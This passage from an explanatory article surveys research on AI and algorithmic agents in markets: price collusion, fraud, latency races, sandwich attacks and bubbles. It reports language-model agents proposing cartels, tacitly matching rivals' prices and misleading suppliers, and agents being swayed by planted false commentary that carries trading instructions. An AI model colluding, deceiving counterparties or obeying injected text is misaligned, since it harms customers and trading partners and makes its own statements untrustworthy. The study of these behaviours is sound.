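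Training worked better. Karten and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, in simulated markets, and the share of firms that survived rose from 21% to 87%. Competing firms that ran on an untrained copy of the model also benefited: 68% of them survived, up from none. But the price settled near $2, twice the cost of the product. The study compares prices with cost instead of with a competitive benchmark, and its overall score rewards profit and does not penalize high prices. An agent that refuses to cut its price would also suit a cartel, so training that prevents ruinous competition could make collusion easier.

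Their second market tested whether buyers' agents could detect fraud. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers, but one fraudster controlled three, six or nine of the sellers. The fraudster advertised poor cars as good ones, so a buyer could pay $45,000 for a car worth $5,000. Buyers could rate sellers afterwards, but the fraudster replaced any false identity whose rating fell too low with a new one that had a good rating. Because the researchers designed this fraud, the experiment measures how well buyers resist deception, not how often agents would choose to deceive.

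The buyers avoided most of the fraud. When nine of the twelve sellers were false, the fraudster got 10% to 17% of the revenue, depending on the buyers' model. But honest sellers suffered too, because suspicious buyers made only about six bids per round, compared with about ten when there were three false sellers.

Telling buyers to compare each car's price, description and seller rating cut the fraudster's share by about 30% when there were six false sellers, and buyers came close to breaking even. Training a buyer's agent with reinforcement learning raised the proportion of false sellers it detected from 88% to 92%. The trained agent was also very cautious, buying from honest sellers only 17% to 33% of the time, and refusing most offers can prevent fraud but also makes the agent's owner miss good deals.

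### The model, the instructions or the messages

An agent's behavior depends on which model runs it. Lee gave every model the same market and instructions, and the results ranged from near-cartel profits to prices that drove customers away. Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also behaved differently in the same Arena. But a company's earlier models are a poor guide to how its next one will behave. GPT-5.5 never joined a cartel, and two months later GPT-5.6 Sol proposed one. Among Anthropic's models, collusion fell with Opus 4.8 and then rose with Fable 5.

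Instructions also affect prices, though not always as intended. In experiments by Fish and colleagues, adding a remark about undercutting to the agents' instructions lowered prices, but telling agents to value early profit had no effect. A direct ban on collusion may not work either. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested one in a market with two sellers, and Lee reports that the ban failed to reduce collusion, while outside enforcement succeeded. Asking a model about its intentions is also unreliable. In October 2024 ChatGPT answered Fish and colleagues that it wouldn't help form a cartel, although GPT-4 agents had already kept prices high in their experiments.

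The effect of the instruction to maximise profit is harder to isolate, because nearly all of these agents had it. Karten and colleagues' stabilizing firms were told to put market stability ahead of short-term profit, and they behaved differently, but their instructions also told them how to set prices. A cleaner test would give the same model a different goal, such as earning a modest profit while treating customers fairly, and let it work out the prices itself.

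The agents in Fish and colleagues' and Lee's experiments reached high prices without exchanging messages. Messages do let sellers agree on a minimum price, divide up trades and threaten anyone who cheats. Lying doesn't require messages between rivals either, since Opus 4.6 misled suppliers even when it ran the only vending machine. A firm that stopped its agent from contacting competitors would prevent the kind of cartel that Sol proposed, but the agent could still watch other sellers' prices and match them, as Fable 5 planned to do after refusing to join a cartel.

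## What automated markets have shown about extraction

Programs have traded with other programs for real money for more than twenty years, first on stock exchanges and later in cryptocurrency markets. Most are rule-based and much simpler than the language models that formed cartels in Andon Labs' simulations. Share trading became cheaper as algorithms spread, but some programs profit by trading ahead of other people's orders, and pricing software seems to have weakened competition between petrol stations.

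### Cheaper trading in New York

Between 2001 and 2005, algorithmic trading on the New York Stock Exchange grew quickly and spreads narrowed. This doesn't prove that algorithms made trading cheaper, since firms may have used them more in stocks that were becoming cheaper to trade anyway. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld found a way to test whether algorithms caused the change in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2008; final version 2011).

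Until 2003, clerks on the exchange floor typed in most changes to the best bid and ask by hand, and could barely keep up. The exchange then began to publish these prices automatically whenever the order book changed. A person gains little from seeing a price slightly sooner, but an algorithm can act on it at once. The exchange switched six stocks on January 29, more than 200 others over the next two months and all the rest on May 27. During the rollout, the researchers could compare stocks that had automatic quotes with stocks that were still waiting for them. Share prices rose in both groups that spring, so a general rise in prices would not by itself explain a difference between them.

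The exchange favoured large, active stocks when choosing which to switch first, especially if the dealer in charge liked new technology. The researchers therefore looked at how each stock changed after the switch, as well as how the two groups differed.

In the most active stocks, the number of electronic orders, cancellations and trades rose by about half, which suggests that algorithms were more active. For the largest stocks, the cost of trading, measured as the gap between the price an investor paid and the midpoint of the bid and ask, fell by 0.17 basis points, or 17 cents on a $10,000 trade. That was about 5% of the usual cost. The researchers found no reliable effect for the smallest stocks.

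Market makers gained too. Hendershott and colleagues found that automatic quotes reduced market makers' losses from trading just before prices moved against them, probably because algorithms could withdraw outdated offers before better-informed traders accepted them. For example, suppose the midpoint is $50.00 and an investor buys a share from a market maker at $50.03. If the midpoint is $50.02 five minutes later, the market maker has earned only one cent instead of three, because replacing the share would now cost about $50.02. Investors got part of the benefit of automatic quotes through lower trading costs, and market makers kept the rest.

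This surprised the researchers, who had expected competition to cut market makers' revenue. They suggest that good algorithms took time to build, so the first firms to have them faced few rivals. The result supports the optimists' prediction, but it comes from a few months of rising prices and can't show how algorithms behave in a crash like the one in 2010.

### Racing to trade at an old price

An algorithm can withdraw an outdated offer only if it is faster than the algorithms that want to accept it. The resulting contest is called a latency race, after the word for delay in a network:

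1. A market maker is offering 400 shares at $50.10.
2. The price of a contract on the whole stock index jumps. Several firms' programs calculate that the share is now worth about $50.13, so the offer is out of date, or stale.
3. The market maker's program sends a message to cancel the offer. Within microseconds, the other firms' programs send orders to buy at $50.10.
4. The exchange handles the messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buy order comes first, its owner gains three cents a share, or $12, at the market maker's expense. The other firms learn that they were too late.

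Everyone in the race saw the index move, and the market maker was about to correct its price. The winner discovered nothing new, so the $12 is extraction. Market makers recover such losses by charging all investors a wider spread.

The problem gets worse as more programs race. If all the programs are equally fast, a market maker loses half its races against one rival and 90% against nine. Faster equipment doesn't help for long if rivals buy it too.

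Ordinary trading records show who won a race but not who lost, so races are hard to detect. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) solved this by using the messages that firms sent to the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. The data covered FTSE 350 shares on 43 trading days in autumn 2015.

Aquilina and colleagues found about one race a minute, or roughly 500 in a trading day, for each of the 100 largest companies. Races most often lasted five to ten millionths of a second, and together they made up about 20% of trading volume. The average race was worth only half a tick (a tick is the smallest step by which a price can move), but the researchers estimate that races collectively act like a tax of 0.5 basis points on trading. They also estimate that markets designed to prevent these races would reduce the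 cost of liquidity by 17%. Extending the results from this one exchange to all others gives a rough estimate of $5 billion a year at stake in share markets worldwide.

On a $10,000 trade, the London tax is 50 cents, about three times the saving that Hendershott and colleagues measured in New York. The two figures don't show that algorithms have made investors worse off overall, because the saving is the effect of a single technical change in 2003, and the tax is measured against a better-designed market, not against one run by people.

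### The sandwich attack

On some cryptocurrency exchanges, a program can see another trader's order before it takes effect and place its own orders on either side. This is a sandwich attack. It happens on decentralised exchanges, which are programs that run on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers. Many of these exchanges have no order book. Customers trade with a pool of two assets, and the pool sets its price by a simple rule:

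dollars in the pool × tokens in the pool = a constant

Buying tokens leaves the pool with fewer tokens and more dollars, so the next token costs more. Orders often wait in a public queue until the operator who assembles the next batch, or block, decides their sequence. A bot that reads the queue can offer the operator a higher fee to go first.

Suppose a pool holds $72,000 and 1,000 tokens, so the constant is 72 million. A customer submits an order to spend $10,000 on tokens, and a bot sees it. Ignoring fees, the attack goes like this:

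| Event | Dollars in pool | Tokens in pool |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 72,000 | 1,000 |
| Bot buys 100 tokens for $8,000 | 80,000 | 900 |
| Customer buys 100 tokens for $10,000 | 90,000 | 800 |
| Bot sells 100 tokens for $10,000 | 80,000 | 900 |

The bot makes $2,000, which is exactly what the customer overpays, since he could have bought the same 100 tokens for $8,000 without it. The bot takes no real risk, brings no information to the market, and doesn't help the customer find a seller, because the pool was already there.

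Customers can protect themselves by setting a minimum number of tokens they will accept. Here the customer's $10,000 would have bought about 122 tokens without the bot. If he had set a minimum of 115, his order would have failed when the trade would have given him only 100. But a bot that can read this limit can make a smaller purchase that leaves him with just over 115 tokens. A very strict limit would also cancel his order whenever ordinary trading moved the price against him.

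### Bots that bid for first place

*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) showed how valuable control over the order of trades had become on Ethereum, then the largest blockchain that could run the programs called smart contracts. Operators called miners assembled Ethereum's blocks. The paper introduced the term "miner extractable value" for the profit miners could make from smart contracts, for example by choosing the order of trades.

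Their measurements cover arbitrage, not sandwich attacks. An arbitrage bot buys a token at one price and immediately sells it at a higher one, in a single transaction that either succeeds completely or fails. Arbitrage can be useful because pools rely on it to keep their prices in line with other markets. But bots also profited from typing errors. In November 2018, somebody offered to buy a token at ten times its market price. Selling to this person would earn a bot about $267, and two bots made 85 bids between them in 14 seconds for the right to go first.

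A new block ended the auction after about five seconds, when the winner's fee was only about $5. The bots kept bidding, and their highest later bid would have cost more than the entire $267 profit. The miner's share of the profit therefore depended largely on when the next block happened to arrive.

Across nearly 139,000 arbitrage trades, the median winner kept 65% of the revenue after paying fees. Most trades attracted no rival bids. When bots did compete, they became faster over the years but began to raise their bids by little more than the minimum, typically 12.5% or 15%. Daian and colleagues prove that two bots can sustain these small raises if each threatens to bid away the entire profit when the other breaks the pattern, but they don't claim that the bots they observed cooperated perfectly. If this was collusion, it directly harmed miners, who earned lower fees.

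### Why hiding orders did not stop the attacks

Traders can avoid the public queue by sending their orders privately to the people who assemble blocks. *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) counted 117,581 sandwich attacks on public orders on Ethereum in November and December 2024. About 37% of victims started using private channels within 60 days of their first attack, and the share rose to 54% among people attacked seven times. Many victims traded again the same day, perhaps because they, like the people with weaker agents in Project Deal, hadn't noticed their loss.

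Private orders were safer, but Mancino and Rezzoli also found 2,932 attacks on them in those two months, which cost the victims about $409,000. One bot carried out nearly two-thirds of the attacks.

*No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) tracks attacks on supposedly protected orders across six blockchains from July 2023 to June 2026. Solana had by far the most. It has no public queue and forwards orders only to the operators who will assemble the next few blocks. Across the study period, 8,631 bots carried out 28 million attacks there and made $383 million before fees.

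At first, many sandwich attacks on Solana relied on a service that showed waiting orders to bots. The service closed in March 2024, and large investment pools later withdrew their support from operators linked to the attacks. The number of attacks fell from a peak of 125,000 a day and settled at about 20,000. The bots had usually placed their trades directly before and after the victim's, but by the end 96% of attacks stretched across more than one block. Victims are now concentrated among the users of a few trading apps, though it is unclear from the data whether the apps leak orders or attract people whose trades are easy to attack.

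Keeping an order secret doesn't help if others can predict it. On Base, another blockchain, three accounts spent a similar amount on a different token roughly every two minutes, more than 230 times. They were almost certainly running a script. A bot or its owner learned the routine, and the bot bought just before each expected purchase without needing to see the order. In one cycle it made 5.5% within seconds. The amounts came to only about $200 in all, but the same method would work against an agent that made larger trades in an equally regular pattern.

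### Petrol stations that stopped undercutting each other

Calvano and colleagues' simulated sellers learned to keep prices high, but it is hard to tell whether real sellers' software does the same, because firms rarely reveal what software sets their prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for signs of such behaviour in Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. German stations must report their price changes to a public database, so the researchers had a detailed record of each station's prices over time.

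They inferred which stations had adopted the software from sudden, lasting changes in behaviour, such as how often a station changed its price and how quickly it responded to a rival. For example, if a station had changed its price four times a day for years and then began to change it ten times a day, its manager was probably no longer setting the prices. Most of these changes came around the time the software became available, which suggests that the method worked.

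Comparing stations with and without the software could still mislead, because a manager might buy it in response to a local change that also affected profits. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions by the brands' headquarters, since a small-town station may get the software from its national brand for reasons unrelated to the town.

Adopting the software raised stations' margins, the difference between the price of petrol and what it costs the station, but only at stations with local competitors. Assad and colleagues also found that in markets with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it. Better forecasts of demand can't easily explain this pattern, since they should also help a station that has no rival, or one whose rival still sets prices by hand. Clark and Ershov, two of Assad's co-authors, conclude that the software may have weakened competition.

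Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. The delay is consistent with the programs learning by trial and error that price cuts were unprofitable. If they had followed a rule to match every price cut immediately, margins should have risen sooner. But managers may also have taken a year to trust the software with higher prices. The researchers couldn't inspect the programs, so they can't tell whether the programs learned or followed rules that their owners gradually adjusted.

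### Who gains when extractors compete

Competition usually protects customers by pushing prices down. In these markets, its effect depended on what a firm had to do to win.

| Market | How to beat a rival | Where the gain goes |
|---|---|---|
| Market making in New York | Offer a better price | Partly to investors |
| Latency races in London | Be faster | To the winners and their equipment suppliers |
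| Sandwich attacks on Ethereum | Pay a higher fee | To attackers and the people who assemble blocks |
| German petrol stations | Charge less | To drivers, unless both stations hold back |

Market makers compete for orders by offering better prices, which directly benefits investors. In a latency race, firms compete by spending money on speed, but a stale offer is worth the same however many of them pursue it. Daian and colleagues note that high-frequency traders build networks costing billions of dollars to gain tiny advantages. Society gets little for this money if the only result is that a price changes a few microseconds earlier.

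Fees don't use up resources in the same way, because someone else receives them, but they don't compensate the victim either. Heimbach and colleagues give a clear example. Ethereum sometimes discards a block because it arrived too late, which exposes the private orders inside. Some of these orders then enter the public queue, where many bots can see them, while the rest are visible only to the few bots that monitor discarded blocks.

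Fees took 11% of the attackers' gross profit when the victims' orders stayed out of the public queue, where few bots could see them, and the median attack earned $37 after fees. For orders that reached the public queue, fees took 76% and the median attack earned one cent. Competition had nearly eliminated the typical attacker's profit, but attacks on these public orders still took an average of about $200 each before fees, compared with about $270 for the less visible orders. Most of the money taken from victims in the public queue went to the recipients of the fees instead of the attackers.

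Price competition between petrol stations would have returned money to drivers, but the two stations in a small market could watch each other's prices and respond within minutes. A third firm can't quickly enter such a market, because it would have to build a petrol station. Sandwich attackers on a public queue find it much harder to keep rivals out, because a new bot needs only some code and a little capital.

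Bots can also compete in a way that benefits the trader whose order they exploit. Some private channels on Ethereum hold auctions where bots bid to trade immediately after a customer whose purchase pushes a price out of line with other pools. The customer receives part of the winning bid, and the rules forbid bots from trading ahead of the customer. But the bots need some information about the order to decide what to bid. Heimbach and colleagues found that 63% of the victims of attacks on private Ethereum orders appeared in the records of at least one such auction. They couldn't prove that the attackers learned of the orders there, but approved bidders in some of the auctions had been able to see everything they needed for a sandwich attack.

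## Do similar agents steady prices or destabilise them?

Breeden feared that similar agents would amplify volatility in a crisis, but similarity could also steady prices if the agents share a good estimate of value. Researchers have recently tested both possibilities in simulated markets of language-model agents. The price stays close to fundamental value in some of these markets and rises to more than 15 times that value in others.

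### Errors that do not cancel

Suppose many agents estimate what a share is worth, each is typically wrong by $10, and the price settles at their average estimate. If their errors are unrelated, some guess too high and others too low, so the errors mostly cancel, but any error they share stays in the price.

Let σ² be the variance of each agent's error, which here is 10² = 100, and let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. When we add up *N* errors, the variance of the total contains σ² once for each agent and ρσ² once for each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ways to pick one agent and then another. Averaging divides the total by *N*, which divides its variance by *N*²:

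variance of the average = [*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²] ÷ *N*² = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

The first part shrinks as more agents join. The second part, ρσ², doesn't depend on *N*, so no number of agents can remove it. With ρ = 0.5, the variance is 5 + 50 = 55 for 10 agents and 0.05 + 50 = 50.05 for 1,000. The square root of the variance gives the typical error in dollars:

| Agents | Typical error if ρ = 0 | Typical error if ρ = 0.5 |
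|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 10 | $3.16 | $7.42 |
| 1,000 | $0.32 | $7.07 |

Going from 10 agents to 1,000 removes 90% of the error if the agents err independently, but only about 5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The formula covers only a single moment. How the error changes afterwards depends on whether the agents trade against a wrong price or follow its movement.

### More capable models trade more alike

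*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) measured this correlation for seven language models. The researchers gave each model 64 trading scenarios that varied in recent price trend, volatility, analysts' opinions and the gap between price and value. Each model traded partly in response to this gap, buying when the share was cheap and selling when it was expensive, which pushes the price towards value. The researchers estimated and subtracted this part of the trading, then compared what was left across the 21 possible pairs of models.

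For a single model, the remainders had a variance of 0.021. By the formula above, averaging any number of models could not reduce this below 0.010, which implies that the correlation between models' remainders was a little under 0.5. Pairs of models that scored higher on general tests of ability had more similar remainders, but pairs from the same company were not reliably more alike than other pairs.

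The remainders reflect sound decisions as well as mistakes. If two models sell because an analyst has found a real problem with a company, their agreement also counts towards the correlation. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers from each model to each scenario. This removes some of the randomness in the models' choices, so two agents making one decision each would probably agree less. Each of the seven models appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the comparisons are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be.

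### A true estimate and a false story

To see what such agents do to prices, Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. Its fundamental value began at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the rounds and fell to $90 after another third. Language-model agents traded alongside noise traders. The agents saw recent prices, their own cash and shares, and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the asset's value. After each round, the price changed by this rule:

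new price = old price + δ × (shares bought − shares sold) ÷ number of agents

Here δ is the price impact. If δ is 2 and agents on average buy three more shares than they sell, the price rises by $6.

The language-model agents in each market all used the same model, and the researchers ran each set-up five times. With all three models, the price stayed closer to value as agents replaced noise traders. Once agents had replaced all the noise traders, the average gap between price and value was $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet is the most capable of the three on general tests, but it placed smaller orders when the price differed from value and so corrected the price more slowly.

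The researchers then added false commentary. In every round, each agent read eight comments that all said the value estimate was 25–30% too high and told it to trade on a lower figure. Suppose the value has just jumped to $120 while the price is still $100. An agent that trusts its estimate buys, but one that believes the comments thinks the asset is worth between $92 and $96, so it sells.

This reversed the earlier result. Each additional agent now made the price less accurate, and when agents made up the whole market, the average error was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders pushed the price towards value, compared with 54% of Haiku's and 68% of Gemini's. When the comments were vague and mixed, every order from all three models pushed the price towards value.

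The models and the price rule stayed the same, so the false comments must have caused the reversal. But the test was extreme, because all the agents read the same comments, which included instructions, and no other source contradicted them. Each set-up was also run only three times. In a real market, some traders would probably not see a false story, and they could profit by buying from those who believed it. Sonnet's poor result fits the paper's title, but three models are too few to show that more capable models are generally easier to mislead.

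### Forecasts that nearly come true

The agents in that market had an estimate of value to guide them. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, made their agents work it out. They repeated a 2008 experiment with people, in which six participants advise pension funds by forecasting the price of an asset over 50 periods. A higher forecast leads a fund to buy more, so the forecasts themselves set the price:

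price = (average forecast + 3) ÷ 1.05

The 3 is the asset's average dividend, and the 1.05 reflects the 5% interest investors could earn elsewhere. The fundamental value is 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is also (60 + 3) ÷ 1.05 = 60. The agents knew the dividend and the interest rate, so they could have calculated the fundamental value, but they didn't know the price equation.

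Suppose all six agents keep forecasting 100. The price is then 103 ÷ 1.05 = 98.10, over 60% more than the asset is worth. The reward depends only on accuracy, and their forecasts are wrong by less than 2, so they earn about 93% of the maximum. An agent that forecasts 60 while the price is near 98 earns nothing, because the reward falls to zero once a forecast is wrong by more than 7.

The equation also pulls the price slowly back towards 60. If every agent uses the latest price as its forecast, the price falls from 100 to 98.10, then to 96.28. It rises above 100 only if the average forecast is above 102, so a bubble requires agents that expect prices to keep rising.

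Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods in a row. They first put six copies of the same model in each market, and tested 15 models between 6 and 20 times each:

| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Bubbles | o3, o3-mini, OLMO-Think and Qwen3-14B in every run, Qwen3-32B in 40% of runs |
| No bubbles, but mostly biased forecasts | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o Mini, Gemma, OLMO-Instruct, Qwen2.5, R1-Llama, R1-Qwen |
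| Price at or very near 60 | GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash |

People had produced bubbles in five of six markets. The rules capped forecasts at 1,000, so the price couldn't go above about 955. Some of the models' bubbles almost reached that price.

The researchers suggest that models of middling ability are the most likely to form bubbles. Weaker models do not project a rising trend far enough ahead, while the strongest calculate that the asset is worth 60. Models in between detect that a rise is accelerating and predict that it will continue. Qwen3-14B, for instance, stopped forming bubbles when the researchers switched off its step-by-step reasoning. If this is right, upgrading a weak model could make a market less stable at first, and further upgrades could then make it more stable.

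### Six different models in one market

Saxena and colleagues then built a market from six different models, two from each row of the table, and ran it 50 times. A bubble formed in 52% of the runs. In 30% the price stayed steady, usually close to 60, and in the other 18% it was unsettled but never rose high enough to count as a bubble. Some bubbles began only in the second half of a run, after 25 fairly quiet periods.

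Only two of the six models form bubbles among copies of themselves, so some of the others must have joined in. If Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had kept forecasting 60, as they do among their own copies, the price could not have passed 660, but it went well above that in some runs.

To find out how these two models adapt, the researchers put each of them in a market with five Qwen3-14B agents. Both started by forecasting 60, found that this earned them little and began to follow the trend. They did it in different ways, which affected both their rewards and the shape of the bubbles:

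| Sixth agent | Its average reward (maximum 1,300) | Periods for the bubble to reach its peak | Periods for the price to halve afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 535.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

With six Qwen3-14B agents, bubbles took 6.6 periods to reach their peak, and the price then took 8.6 periods to halve. GPT-5 Mini slowed the rise by blending the trend with its estimate of value. Gemini-3-Flash predicted the other agents' forecasts and based its own on them. It earned more than any other agent in its market, and the bubbles rose and collapsed faster.

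This is close to what Hall imagined in Flo, the agent that studies other traders instead of fundamental value. Saxena and colleagues' claim that Gemini exploited the weaker agents seems too strong, because agents were rewarded for accuracy and Gemini's earnings didn't come out of anyone else's. The Qwen agents earned only about 4% less alongside Gemini than alongside GPT-5 Mini. The experiment gives better evidence that a capable agent can sharpen price swings than that it can take money from the others.

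Gemini may also have been helped by descriptions of the 2008 experiment in its training data. It sometimes mentioned the price equation, which was not in its instructions. The researchers searched the models' explanations for signs of prior knowledge and asked each model to identify the experiment and its main result. Four models identified the experiment, and a fifth, Gemini-2.5-Flash, could give only the result. None could state how high prices had risen in the bubbles among people.

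Saxena and colleagues conclude that this knowledge doesn't explain their main results. The behaviour of o3 supports that conclusion, since the model recognised the experiment and still formed a bubble every time. But the three models that priced the asset correctly were all among the five with some prior knowledge, and they might be less steady in a market not described in their training data.

### Agents that ignore the crowd

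An experiment at the Federal Reserve seems to suggest the opposite. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, found that language models herd less than people do. They repeated a study that the economists Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time and can see what earlier traders did. A market maker adjusts the price after each trade.

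In one version, the market maker knows that every trader has a hint, so the price fully reflects the earlier trades and traders always do best by following their own hints. The four models followed their hints in 61% of decisions on average, and the professionals in 46%. In the other version, the market maker doubts that anyone has real information and moves the price too slowly. The models followed their hints in 97% of these decisions, and the professionals in 51%. The models never herded in either version, and when they ignored a hint, they traded against the crowd.

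This independence was not always wise. If the price moves too slowly, a run of purchases is good evidence that the asset is worth 100, and a trader can profit by joining in. In a later version of the paper, Hansen and Lee (2026) describe a round in which four earlier traders had bought, one had sold and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimated that the asset was worth 70 on average with a good hint and 30 with a bad one, so it chose to buy if the hint was good and sell if it was bad. It had ignored the earlier trades. Given those trades, the asset was worth 96 on average with a good hint and 83 with a bad one, so the model should have bought either way.

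In this version, following the crowd would have been the best choice in about 37% of the models' decisions. When Hansen and Lee told the models which decisions these were, the models herded in 47% of all decisions, and their average profit rose from 3.8 to 15 in the experiment's currency. Trading firms will presumably tune their agents for profit, so these agents may herd more than ordinary models do.

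Hansen and Lee also simulated longer markets of 100 trades, in which agents behaved like these better-informed models. In three-quarters of the simulations, the final price was within 0.13 of the true value, but in the worst case, after misleading early hints, it was off by 99.99. This matches Hall's prediction that prices would usually be accurate and occasionally very wrong.

One variation shows how agents can make the same mistake without copying each other. The original hints were white for good news and blue for bad. When the researchers changed the colours to red for good news and green for bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold on good news and bought on bad in every decision. The newer Claude 3.7 was unaffected. Hansen and Lee did not study what happens when many firms rely on the same model and so share its flaws.

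### Rumours and instructions

Other simulations also give mixed results. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports prices near fundamental value, whether the agents all ran on one model or on several. Their portfolios were also more similar than people's, which suggests that their strategies varied less. The agents in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) behaved more like people. They expected recent price movements to continue, and they were too quick to sell shares that had risen and too slow to sell shares that had fallen.

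In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a market with an order book and gave each agent a role, such as value investor, momentum trader or market maker. The agents followed their instructions even when this lost them money, and the mix of roles determined whether bubbles formed. A momentum trader told to follow trends may therefore keep buying into a bubble even as it loses money. Lopez-Lira also warns that agents built on similar models might respond to market conditions in correlated ways.

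In *TwinMarket* (2025), 100 AI investors traded ten stock indexes over five simulated months and could also influence each other through a social network. All of them ran on GPT-4o, but they had different personalities and beliefs. Despite their different personalities, rumours and changes of mood spread through the network and moved prices, and some beliefs came true because enough agents acted on them.

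### Why the results differ

These experiments conflict less than they seem to, because their markets differed in the information the agents had, the models they ran on and how their decisions affected the price.

| Experiment | What each agent knew | Models in one market | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Lee | Its own private hint and earlier trades | One | Little herding |
| Ross and colleagues, ordinary market | An estimate of value | One, with noise traders | Price close to value |
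| Ross and colleagues, false commentary | The same estimate and comments rejecting it | One, with noise traders | Price far from value |
| Saxena and colleagues, identical agents | Dividend, interest rate and past prices | One | Anything from a steady price to a bubble |
| Saxena and colleagues, mixed agents | Dividend, interest rate and past prices | Six | Bubbles in about half of runs |

Information has the clearest effect, because Ross and colleagues changed only the commentary and got the opposite result. Hansen and Lee's agents looked so independent because they received separate hints with unrelated errors and mostly ignored the only information they shared, the record of earlier trades. But real trading agents will often read the same news.

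Language models may also give more weight to text than to other traders' actions. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, cites a study in which models largely copied the analyst rating in a report, even when the rating was fake. Agents that ignore other traders' sales might still all sell after reading the same confident article.

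The choice of model also affects whether prices stay steady. Saxena and colleagues gave every model the same information and price equation, but some settled at a price of 60 while others pushed it above 900.

The third difference is how strongly the agents' expectations feed back into the price. In *Machine Spirits*, a $1 rise in the average forecast raised the price by 95 cents, which then seemed to justify the higher forecast. Ross and colleagues' agents also moved the price, but a higher price didn't raise their estimate of value, so in the ordinary market they sold when the price went too high.

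Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, use a mathematical model to separate the effects of feedback from those of similarity. In their model, agents that make similar errors cause extra volatility, but they amplify a shock only if their predictions also affect the value they are trying to predict. This can happen if, for example, a fall in a company's share price makes it harder for the company to raise money, or if developers retrain their agents on prices that the agents have distorted.

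Meng and Chen summarise the amplification as 1 ÷ (1 − *r*), where *r* is the size of each further price movement as a share of the one that caused it. If *r* is 0.2, a $1 fall causes another 20 cents, then 4 cents and so on, totalling $1.25. They estimate from the holdings of nearly 11,000 American investment managers between 2013 and 2024 that *r* is between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18–54% larger. These figures are rough. The researchers infer the use of AI from the growing similarity of managers' portfolios, which could have other causes, and they acknowledge that their estimate of the feedback doesn't prove cause and effect.

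### Does a mix of models protect a market?

By the reasoning of Ross and colleagues, using a variety of models would remove only some of the error that agents share. They divide an agent's error, the part of its trading that doesn't correct the price, into what it shares with agents on related models, what it shares with every agent in the market and what is its own. Suppose that in the earlier example, with a variance of 100, these parts contribute 20, 30 and 50. If a very large number of agents all use related models, the variance of their average error is 20 + 30 = 50. If half of them switch to an unrelated model, it falls to 10 + 30 = 40. With many unrelated models it approaches 30, but it can't go lower, because every agent still shares that part.

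The shared part may have little to do with AI. In Ross and colleagues' simulations, it arose mostly because all the agents started with the same cash and shares, and so ran out at about the same time. Giving them different starting portfolios would reduce this effect, but using different models would not. False news that reaches every agent also adds to the shared part.

Ross and colleagues go further and say that using models from more companies does not address the main cause of correlated behaviour. Their evidence is thin. They list two models from each of four companies, so a test with seven of them includes only three same-company pairs. Two models from one company can also differ a great deal, as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 did when the colours were reversed. Comparing many copies of one model with a mixture of models would be more useful, but their test of correlation didn't include copies.

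The mixed markets in *Machine Spirits* come closer to that comparison, and they show that variety can help or harm. Markets with six copies of Qwen3-14B always formed a bubble, those with six copies of Gemini-3-Flash never did, and those with six different models, including these two, did about half the time. Adding one steady model was not enough, since every market with five Qwen3-14B agents and one other agent produced a bubble. But Saxena and colleagues tried only one combination of six different models, and others might behave differently.

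A market needs agents that keep acting on fundamental value when most of the others do not. Suppose two of the six agents always forecast the fundamental value of 60. If the other four raise their forecasts by $1, the price rises by 63 cents, compared with 95 cents if all six raise theirs, so a bubble is harder to sustain. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini could have steadied the price in this way, but they stopped acting on fundamental value because it earned them nothing.

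The experiment may overstate how much similar agents destabilise prices, because it rewarded them only for predicting the next price. A real trader who thinks an asset is worth 60 can sell it at 300 and profit when the price falls, if they can afford to wait. Much depends on whether owners will let their agents lose money for months before the bet pays off, or will replace them with agents that follow the trend.

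Giving agents different instructions could provide some of the variety that using different models doesn't. Lopez-Lira's value investors and momentum traders behaved differently because he had given them different instructions. But banks that all want the highest return this year may choose similar instructions, and often the same model. Timing may matter even more than instructions or models, because a market can absorb similar sales more easily when they are spread out over time.

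A firm that looks only at its own agent's results may see short, tolerable losses and miss a danger to the wider market. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) analyses an agent that buys after the price rises and sells after it falls, each time trading a fixed fraction of its maximum holding. If the fraction is a quarter, the agent never has more than four periods of serious losses in a row, because by then it has sold everything. But market-wide stress lasts longer when more agents trade this way. To detect this pattern, somebody would have to compare trades across many firms, and Ren and colleagues found no study that had done so for AI agents in a live market.

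## Crashes and feedback loops in real automated markets

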